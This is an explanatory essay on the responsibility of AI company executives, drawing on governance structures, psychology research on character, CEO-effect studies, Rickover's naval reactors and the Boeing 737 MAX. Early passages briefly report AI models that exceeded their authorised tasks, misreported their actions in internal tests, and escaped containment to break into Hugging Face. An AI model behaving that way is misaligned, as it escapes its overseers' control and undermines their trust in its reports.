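# The character of technology leaders and their responsibility for the risks of what they build

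## What do AI executives decide, and in what senses are they responsible?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At each company, a few AI executives (the chief executive and any other senior officer with authority over the models) decide what to train, what to release and when to stop. Several of these executives say the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* recounts Anthropic's warning that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. People who hear such warnings tend to ask what kind of person would give them and keep building. The answer matters only to the extent that these executives actually make the decisions.

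On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had gone beyond its authorised task in internal tests and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press.

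Several people at OpenAI can say no to releasing a model. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The reviewers may take their findings to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, sits above them. That committee, together with the full board, has authority to delay a launch, as Jay Peters of The Verge reported in September 2024.

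Fewer people can approve a model's release than can block it. Under the version of its safety rules that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the advisory group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision to deploy. Jain's staff could stop a model by persuading Altman or his delegate, the committee could stop it over his objection, and nobody below him could release it if he refused. But company leaders brief the committee on the test results, so its veto depends heavily on what they choose to tell it.

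### The decisions that reach the top

Outsiders see executives' decisions to release a model, but executives decide earlier whether to start or pause a training run. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new security requirements. The break-in happened during testing, so refusing to release the models would not have prevented it.

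A decision to release a model is rarely a plain yes or no. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, although with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates this capability as "Critical" and describes stronger protections against harmful use. The rating comes from OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards or for a halt. Executives also decide what goes into these frameworks, even though the rules bind them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. A rewrite can tighten the rules or loosen them.

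Executives also decide how to divide staff and computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which the company cannot then spend on training. Staff are harder to count from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A chief executive who signs contracts on that scale has probably settled a good deal about how cautious the company can be in later years,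 because it must find the money to honour them.

Executives also decide what to disclose when something goes wrong, and how soon. OpenAI disclosed several more incidents after the one in July, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted, and researchers and officials called for stronger oversight in response. Outsiders need this information to judge executives' other decisions well, so a leader who hides incidents also weakens every other check on the company.

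AI executives also choose their customers. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). A decision about military use can depend on what a leader thinks a government should be able to do, and testing the model can't settle that question.

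### Who can overrule or remove them

A chief executive's character matters most where nobody can overrule them. The five companies differ a lot in how easily others can do so, and the evidence varies in quality. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before it sold shares to the public in November, describes its arrangements at length. The entries below on Meta and on SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rely on a press report, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

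| Company and head | Who can remove or overrule the head | Who controls that body | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The company's board; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove directors | OpenAI's restructuring terms, October 2025 |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | The board of seven | An independent trust elects four directors; the co-founders' votes decide the other three | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
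| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | The chief executive and board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | The board, in form | Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Deccan Chronicle |
| xAI: Elon Musk | The board of SpaceX, in form | Musk has "significant" voting power through a special class of shares | Deccan Chronicle |

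Only Hassabis has a boss in the everyday sense. Zuckerberg is at the other extreme, because he has the votes to replace directors who displease him at the next board election. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board and can remove the directors it has elected. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through those directors. The seven co-founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, and the share lapses once the holding company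 has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. KSL reported that Anthropic has also used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles board nominations.

It is unclear how far the trust could restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

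Only three for-profit companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors, a structure that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examine in a paper reported by Fortune (2026). The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's ended up in a bitter dispute with its parent company, OpenAI's arrangement has already broken down once, and Anthropic is the third. Under a trust of this kind, the character of four or five trustees matters as well as that of the founders.

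### Four senses of "responsible"

People who call an executive responsible for what a model does may mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and four are useful here. Causal responsibility means having brought something about or failed to prevent it, and it applies to storms as well as people. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame, which depends on what someone knew, how free they were and why they acted. Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job. Legal responsibility means liability to a penalty or a claim, or a duty that a court can enforce.

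Many people share causal responsibility for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The evaluators who found the faults contributed to it, as did Jain, if her advice influenced the decision, and Altman, if he approved the decision or let it stand. The staff who trained the model also contributed, because they produced the faulty model.

How much credit anyone deserves is less clear. The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI and came a day before its annual developer conference. But outsiders can't tell whether a company held a model back because it could hurt people or because another incident would lead regulators to act against it. If OpenAI had released the model and it had done serious harm, the test results would have counted heavily against whoever approved the release, because that person could not have pleaded ignorance.

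The duties of a role apply whatever the outcome. Jain must pass bad results upward, the chief executive must weigh them, and the committee must question both. A committee member who approved a model without reading the papers would already have failed in their duty, even if the model never hurt anyone.

The shelved model raises the fewest legal questions, since no customer received it and so none can claim that it harmed them. If OpenAI had released it, a claimant would most likely have sued the company, and it is harder to hold an executive personally liable. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Because the accusation includes "knowingly", the legal claim involves a moral consideration, namely what the builders were aware of.

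Company law can also allow leaders to do the right thing without requiring it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In its explanation of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic argues that this legal form lets directors weigh the wider effects of deploying a system but does not make them directly accountable to the public. Directors may therefore vote against a profitable release for the public's sake, but the public has no obvious way to hold them accountable if they vote for it.

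### The problem of many hands

All this assumes that one can identify a responsible person, which is difficult in a large organisation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's policies, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

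Thompson rejected two common answers to the question of who is responsible for an organisation's decisions. The first holds the person at the top responsible, but that person may have had little to do with the decision, and a leader who announces that he takes full responsibility often ends the inquiry with few consequences for himself. The second spreads responsibility over the whole organisation, so nobody in particular has to answer for anything.

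His own answer is to judge each person separately, by whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion of a kind that excuses. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have been expected to know, and the involvement of others excuses no one. On this account, several people can each bear a great deal of responsibility for the same outcome, because holding one person more responsible does not make the others less so.

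Thompson's questions apply fairly well to an AI company. An evaluator who softened a damning report would be responsible for what followed, however junior. So would a chief executive who had arranged for bad results never to reach him, because he would have caused his own ignorance. Faults in the company's structure don't excuse everyone either, since somebody usually could have fixed them and didn't. This applies most to executives, who set the reporting lines, thresholds and budgets. In practice, outsiders have trouble answering Thompson's questions because they need to know who knew what, and when, and the company keeps those records.

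### Character and moral deliberation

Character means a person's lasting dispositions, such as honesty, courage or ambition, that show across many situations. Moral deliberation is reasoning about whether and how one ought to act, including a readiness to change course when the reasons change. Portraits of AI executives tend not to distinguish the two. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose into three sketches. Amodei is the "survivalist", who has likened himself to the nuclear physicist Leo Szilard and believes he must build the technology before reckless people do. Altman is the "seller", and former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. Hassabis is the "scientist", competing hard in a race he did not want. These judgements are second-hand at best, and colleagues who left to found a rival are not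 neutral witnesses.

Even if the kindest version of each sketch were true, a well-meaning leader could still reason badly. To judge whether a particular model will keep to its instructions, he needs evidence as well as honesty and courage, and that evidence reaches him through people whose pay and standing depend on him. His good intentions can also mislead him. If he is sure that he is the careful one, he can defend every next step by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise take it. But few people are good at comparing their own caution with their rivals', and if each of the five heads sincerely believed he was the most careful, at least four would be wrong.

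A race makes this harder to correct. In a race, each developer hurries because it expects its rivals to do so, and a leader who would prefer to go slowly may conclude that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to somebody else. Umoh (2026) observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September 2026 depend on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. That reasoning may be sound, but it may also be an excuse for not stopping, and the two probably feel much alike to the leader. The best test available is whether he can name beforehand a finding that would make him stop even if his rivals carried on, and whether he does stop when it turns up.

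## Does it matter for safety who runs an organisation?

Anyone who expects an honest or brave executive to stop when the evidence points to danger assumes that character governs what people do under pressure. Psychologists have doubted this for about a century. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal, and found that a child who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in another. Philosophers began discussing the same doubt in the 1990s, and many relied on an experiment with trainee ministers.

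### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to a nearby building and record a short talk. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops for a beaten stranger after two religious officials have walked past him. Others had to speak about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

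Sixteen of the 40 students did something to help. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent helped, compared with 45 per cent of those who had to go straight over and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and on several occasions a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. But 53 per cent of the students assigned the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, and an experiment on 40 people can easily miss a real effect of that size. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook, the nearest thing here to a measure of character, did not predict who would help.

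Situationism is the view that circumstances predict behaviour better than character does. Gilbert Harman defended a strong version in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), arguing that people routinely attribute conduct to character when circumstances explain it better, and that ordinary character traits may not exist. John Doris was more moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have narrow, local traits, so that someone might be reliably honest with money but unreliable in other ways, but he found little evidence of honesty or compassion that holds up across very different situations. He advised people to rely less on their character to resist temptation and to work harder at avoiding it. A board that followed this advice would worry less about whom it hires as chief executive and more about the deadlines and bonuses it sets.

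In Darley and Batson's seminary experiment, the correlation between hurry and helping was 0.37 or 0.42, depending on how they scored the help, so hurry accounted for 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in helping. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out in 1983 that several famous demonstrations of the power of circumstances found correlations of roughly 0.4. Critics of personality research had complained that its measures rarely do better than 0.3 or 0.4. Circumstances therefore matter a good deal, but nobody has shown that character has no effect.

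The main reply to situationism is that traits predict averages over many acts much better than they predict single acts. Seymour Epstein made this case in 1979, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that any two acts by the same person, in different situations, correlate at only r = 0.2. If one averages n acts and compares them with the average of n other acts by the same person, the correlation rises to

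nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 acts on each side, the correlation is 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. But the correlation between 20 acts and the next single act is about 0.41, and a longer record cannot raise it above 0.45 (the square root of 0.2).

A chief executive takes part in thousands of decisions about budgets, appointments and what happens to people who bring bad news, so character should show in the average of those decisions. Past conduct is a much weaker guide to a single decision, such as whether to halt a particular launch, especially if the executive has never faced a choice with so much at stake.

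Darley and Batson also found that, among the 16 students who helped, religious outlook predicted the kind of help they gave, a result situationists mention less often. Some persisted with their own plan, such as taking the man for coffee, however often he said he was fine, while those who treated religion as an open search for meaning tended to listen to him. Darley and Batson suggested that circumstances control whether people stop, because they decide that instantly, but that deciding how to help takes longer and leaves room for personality. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 16 people. But most decisions about safety take weeks or months, so it slightly supports the view that character matters.

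Some of the students who hurried past didn't seem callous. They told the experimenters afterwards that they had not realised at the time that the man might need help. Others had noticed but had not wanted to let down the person waiting for them, and they looked anxious when they arrived. An executive racing against competitors could fail in either of these ways without being a bad person.

### What happens when the leader changes

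Psychology experiments can't measure how much a leader changes a whole organisation, so researchers look for leader effects, the part of an organisation's results that is due to its leader rather than to circumstances or chance. The obvious method, comparing results before and after a change of leader, can exaggerate the new leader's effect, because boards sack chief executives when things go badly, and very bad results often improve anyway.

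Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office. From data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they selected 57 who had died of natural causes or in accidents, leaving out assassinations because a failing economy might provoke one. They then compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than in ordinary years.

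Changes in growth after a leader's death had a variance 31 per cent higher than normal. On average growth neither rose nor fell, as expected, since a successor may be better or worse than the person who died. From the higher variance, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation above the average (better than about 84 per cent of the others) adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect vanished.

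Jones and Olken found that leaders affected economic growth in autocracies, by an estimated 2.1 percentage points a year, but could not detect an effect in democracies. The effect was strongest among autocrats with no parties or legislature to constrain them. If the pattern carries over to companies, it should matter more who runs Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders, than who runs Google DeepMind, whose head reports to someone else. Jones and Olken also checked whether wars started or stopped when leaders died and found nothing unusual, but wars are so rare that their method would probably have missed an effect. Catastrophic accidents are also rare, so research on them has the same problem.

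In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) studied slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. If a manager's first firm made unusually many acquisitions for a firm of its kind, and his second firm began to do so after he arrived, he probably had something to do with it. Bertrand and Schoar controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the year, and things like the firm's size and cash flow, then measured how much better they could explain the firm's decisions by adding the identity of its managers.

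Knowing the managers explained about four percentage points more of the variation on average, and about 11 points more for the number of acquisitions. A manager in the top quarter raised the rate of return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) later applied the same method to risk and found that managers also help to explain why some firms are more exposed than others to swings in the whole market.

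Bertrand and Schoar warned that they were not estimating causal effects, since firms don't choose their managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand will look for someone who likes expanding. They partly answered this by showing that the changes began after the manager arrived, not in the three years before, but a board could also wait for its new hire before acting.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested the claim using departures unrelated to the firm's performance, much as Jones and Olken had done with heads of state. Company policy changed no more than usual after these departures. It changed more than usual after departures that the board had a hand in, and the change was larger where the board probably had a wider choice of successors. They concluded that managers don't carry a personal style from one employer to the next. On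 this evidence, who runs a company still matters, but much of the effect comes from the board that picked the chief executive. Someone who wants a more careful chief executive may therefore need to get more careful directors first.

### How much of it is luck?

A chief executive can look brilliant because he happened to serve in good years. The management researcher Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the measured effect of chief executives could be such luck. Suppose a company's yearly profit depends only on the roll of a die, and two people run it for three years each. Their average profits will probably differ, even though neither person had any effect on them.

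| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chief executive | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second chief executive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average roll over all six years is 3.5. If you square each year's distance from 3.5 and add up the results, you get the total variation, 17.5. If you replace each year's roll with the average for whoever was chief executive that year and repeat the calculation, you get 13.5. The identity of the chief executive therefore "explains" 13.5 out of 17.5, or 77 per cent, of the variation in profits, even though dice determined the profits.

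These rolls are an extreme case, but a typical set would also produce some effect. If you shuffled the same six rolls in every possible way, the two chief executives would explain 20 per cent of the variation on average. The average share explained by pure chance is (k − 1) / (N − 1), where k is the number of chief executives and N the number of years. With ten years each, the two would explain only about 5 per cent by chance. Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says* reported a similar point from Fitza, that most chief executives don't stay long enough for good and bad luck to even out.

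Fitza then did the same thing with real companies. The identity of the chief executive accounted for 17.7 per cent of the variation in return on assets. When he replaced the real returns with random numbers, it still accounted for 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only 4 or 5 per cent could clearly be told apart from chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with a similar sample and got 18.0 per cent with real data and 11.0 per cent with random data. The rule from the dice predicts the second number almost exactly. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives in 1,399 firms, so it needed 2,228 more labels than the firms alone would. Dividing 2,228 by 20,347, one less than the number of yearly results, gives 10.95 per cent. Because this inflation is so regular, statisticians have a standard correction for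 it, called adjusted R-squared. When Quigley and Graffin applied it, the effect fell to zero in the random data and to 13.0 per cent in the real data.

They also used a multilevel model, which gives less weight to averages based on only a few years. It attributed 21.8 per cent of the variation in real data to chief executives, compared with 0.1 per cent in random data. This seems a good answer to the objection that the effect is random chance, but it's less clear that it accounts for luck that lasts, as luck in business often does. If the oil price is high for five years and an oil company has the same chief executive throughout, the model can't separate their effects unless it already accounts for the oil price. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is still mostly luck.

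Estimates of the chief executive's share of the variation in profit run from about 4 to about 22 per cent, and the higher ones depend on the method of calculation. When Quigley and Graffin attributed variation to the chief executive before the industry or the firm, the figure jumped to 52.8 per cent. They also accept that this research measures association, not necessarily cause. Quigley et al. (2021) still see growing evidence that the effect is large, and that it differs between countries. The effect is probably real but smaller than business magazines suggest. However, a leader can raise profits while making products less safe, so these estimates don't show how much leaders affect safety.

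### Fraud, injuries and deaths

Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith came closer to measuring character in *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015). They checked whether American executives had broken the law in their private lives, including through traffic offences, drink-driving and domestic violence, and whether they owned very expensive cars, boats or houses. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Those with expensive possessions were not, but when the chief executive had them, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud and unintentional reporting errors were more common.

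This counts against the strong form of situationism, under which an executive's conduct on the road or at home should not predict how he handles the accounts. It fits the idea that some disregard for rules carries over from one part of a person's life to another. But Davidson and his colleagues could not assign executives to companies at random, and a board that overlooks a candidate's criminal record may overlook other things too. The result on luxury is perhaps more useful for safety, because it suggests that a leader who breaks no rules can still do harm by being lax about controls on everybody else.

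Much of the fast-growing research on workplace injuries concerns the confidence of chief executives. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates at firms with overconfident chief executives. They traced the difference to heavier workloads and a weaker safety culture. It was larger where headquarters made more of the decisions, and smaller where unions and corporate governance were strong. Yet other research, on industrial accidents between 1992 and 2015, has linked overconfident chief executives with fewer accidents, so it isn't settled whether overconfidence makes workplaces more or less safe. Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually have to infer an executive's confidence indirectly, for example from how long they hold on to their stock options.

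Other studies have looked at leaders' experience. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal tracked more than 500 chief executives of large American firms and linked experience of disasters with safer workplaces, according to Education News Canada (2026). Claims Journal (2026), reporting on the same study, noted earlier findings that overconfidence and pay in company shares can make safety policies worse. *Leading safely* links general management experience with fewer injuries, especially at firms that are short of money or face fierce competition. All these findings are correlations between one trait and one outcome, and if researchers test enough traits, some will correlate with safety by chance.

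A Canadian research team surveyed 2,714 employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organisations, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety. The team found that chief executives influenced injuries indirectly, by shaping what their senior managers cared about, which in turn shaped what supervisors cared about. If that's right, a leader's private convictions about safety do little good unless the managers and supervisors below come to share them.

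The strongest evidence that a change of leaders can save lives comes from hospitals in Chile. A 2003 law required public hospitals to recruit their heads by open competition and raised their pay. Hospitals adopted the new system at different times, so Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet. Before the change, 2.6 per cent of patients died in hospital. That rate fell by about 8 per cent over the next three years, or roughly two fewer deaths for every thousand patients.

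Muñoz and Otero tested other explanations for the result. They found no sign that hospitals had begun to admit healthier patients, or that more people were dying at home or in neighbouring hospitals. A change of head had no effect by itself. Hospitals also did not improve when the old head won the competition and stayed on under the new terms, which suggests that the gains came from different people rather than from the same people working harder.

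Most of the improvement under the new hospital heads came from those with management training, whether or not they were doctors. Before the reform, 99 per cent of heads were doctors. Muñoz and Otero caution that better managers may be more likely to study management. Either way, nobody in Chile picked these heads for their honesty or courage. Muñoz and Otero also mention research on English hospitals, by Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun, which found that chief executives had little effect on performance. Good leaders can evidently affect whether people live or die, but that depends on the system they work in, and much of the effect that people credit to character may come from competence.

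### Rickover and the naval reactors

Statistics of this kind require many leaders and many accidents. When a technology has only a few leaders and its worst accidents are rare, we have to rely on individual cases. People who think one person can make a dangerous technology safe often cite Admiral Hyman Rickover.

Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of reactors, so the customer for the reactors and the official who approved them were largely the same man. The Navy's reactors have now logged more than 7,000 years of operation between them, and the Navy reports no reactor accident in that time.

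Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan's *Nuclear Navy* (1974) describes an incident that shows how Rickover worked. In September 1954, a minor steam pipe burst during a dockside test on the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had fitted ordinary welded pipe where the design called for seamless pipe, and its records did not show where else it had made the same mistake. Rickover was under great pressure to get the submarine to sea, but he had all the suspect piping torn out and replaced, not only the broken section. The *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955.

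He also made sure that bad news would reach him. Duncan explains in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that Rickover put his own representatives in the shipyards and laboratories, and that they reported directly to him rather than to the managers whose work they watched. He personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join the programme, thousands over the years. He also insisted that a named person be responsible for every piece of work, which is a practical answer to the problem of many hands.

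Few people would call Rickover virtuous in every respect. He bullied subordinates, and in 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for him. This fits Doris's view that character traits can be specific to particular situations. Rickover was extraordinarily scrupulous about engineering but much less so about gifts, and a general test of honesty might well have kept him out of the job.

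Rickover's caution had drawbacks, too. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy thinks a pipe probably failed and the reactor then shut itself down, as designed, which left the crew without the power to drive the boat to the surface. The rules of the time put protecting the reactor ahead of restarting it quickly. Rickover's organisation later developed a faster restart.

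### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the opposite sort of example. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The main source on the decisions behind the crashes is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a September 2020 report by the staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee.

Boeing made its first big choice in a hurry. Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines in December 2010, and in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks of that order its chief executive, James McNerney, and the board decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

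Boeing's managers then set a commercial target that shaped the engineering. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. From then on, anyone at Boeing who thought pilots needed simulator training was arguing for something that would cost the company a great deal of money.

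The new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing's engineers therefore added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

People inside Boeing noticed parts of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and he judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing's engineers later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, and in 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot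 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without fully knowing how the system had changed.

In 2017 Boeing found that a light meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Much like Rickover's burst pipe, the defect was small and probably harmless in itself, but it gave reason to ask what else had gone wrong. Boeing's staff decided that the fault did not affect safety and put off the repair until a software update due in 2020. They did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

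By then Dennis Muilenburg had succeeded McNerney. He was an aerospace engineer who had joined Boeing as an intern, so the popular complaint that accountants had taken over from engineers doesn't fit him very well. After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and began work on a fix for MCAS. The FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing and the FAA let the fleet keep flying, and the second crash came three months later. Even then, Muilenburg at first argued against grounding it. The board dismissed him in December 2019, and shareholders later sued the directors.

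### What the leaders did, and what else was at work

Money could explain much of the difference between how Rickover and Boeing's leaders treated safety, even if they cared about it equally. Congress paid for Rickover's reactors, and no rival could take his customer away while he replaced the pipes. At Boeing, every month of delay gave Airbus more sales. But Boeing spent more than $40 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded a second sensor and simulator training for everyone. Competition explains why its leaders hurried in 2011, but not why they had so little room for caution afterwards, since they chose how much of the company's cash to return to shareholders.

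The two cases differ less in regulation than one might expect. Rickover more or less approved his own reactors, and Boeing's employees carried out many of the checks on the MAX on the FAA's behalf, a delegation Congress had encouraged. Outside control was weak in both organisations, so safety depended heavily on internal standards. Jones and Olken's work suggests that leaders have a large effect under such conditions. That effect can be good or bad, so a country that relied on finding another Rickover each time would be taking a considerable risk.

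Rickover chose a fairly forgiving kind of reactor, cooled by pressurised water, and stuck with it. But the Soviet navy used similar reactors in most of its submarines and had several serious accidents, including a coolant leak on the *K-19* in 1961 that killed eight of the crew within weeks. That same year, an experimental US Army reactor exploded in Idaho and killed three men, though the Army had the same government backing as Rickover and help from the same civilian agency. These comparisons suggest that the way Rickover ran his programme made a difference, but the Army's reactor was of another design and the Soviet programme differed from his in almost every other way too.

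The Navy's record also continued after he left. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order that gave the director of the programme an eight-year term and formalised the two overlapping posts Rickover had held, and Congress later made it law. The programme has had no reactor accident in more than four decades under other directors. Either Rickover built habits that lasted without him, or money, reactor design and naval discipline had contributed more to safety than his admirers think, and we can't tell which from the record. We are also more likely to hear of leaders like him when they succeed, because historians write books about the fierce perfectionist whose reactors worked and seldom about those whose projects failed.

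The MAX's engineering could be fixed at modest cost. Airbus put new engines on an old design without a comparable disaster, and the version of the MAX that returned to service in late 2020 compares two sensors and limits what MCAS can do. Probably neither McNerney nor Muilenburg knew the details of MCAS before the first crash. But they controlled the targets, and whether an engineer with a doubt could take it to someone who wasn't also responsible for cost and schedule. Rickover read reports about welds, while Boeing's top managers spent much more of their time on costs, orders and delivery dates. This difference fits the theory in Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers in complex settings give their scarce attention to what they already know well, so small differences in expertise can grow into very different behaviour.

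Replacing the chief executive did not end Boeing's safety problems. McNerney launched the MAX, and Muilenburg was in charge when it crashed. Under the next chief executive, David Calhoun, who had sat on Boeing's board since 2009, a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. Three chief executives in a row had serious safety trouble, which suggests that the cause lay partly in something that outlasted each of them. As Fee and colleagues would point out, much the same board had chosen the last two.

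The strongest argument that a different chief executive would have mattered at Boeing concerns the period between the two crashes. Muilenburg knew by then that MCAS had contributed to the first crash, and he had the authority to ask airlines to stop flying the aircraft. Because nobody did, 157 people died in the second crash. He later told Congress that he would have decided differently if he had known then what he had since learned. But FAA officials, who had no share price to protect, also let the aircraft keep flying, despite an estimate of 15 more crashes.

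## What did the makers of the atomic bomb decide, and what did their choices change?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project knew they were building something dangerous, while Boeing's managers did not think of the 737 MAX that way. The project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, made the first nuclear weapons. American crews dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and between 150,000 and 220,000 people died then or later, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*.

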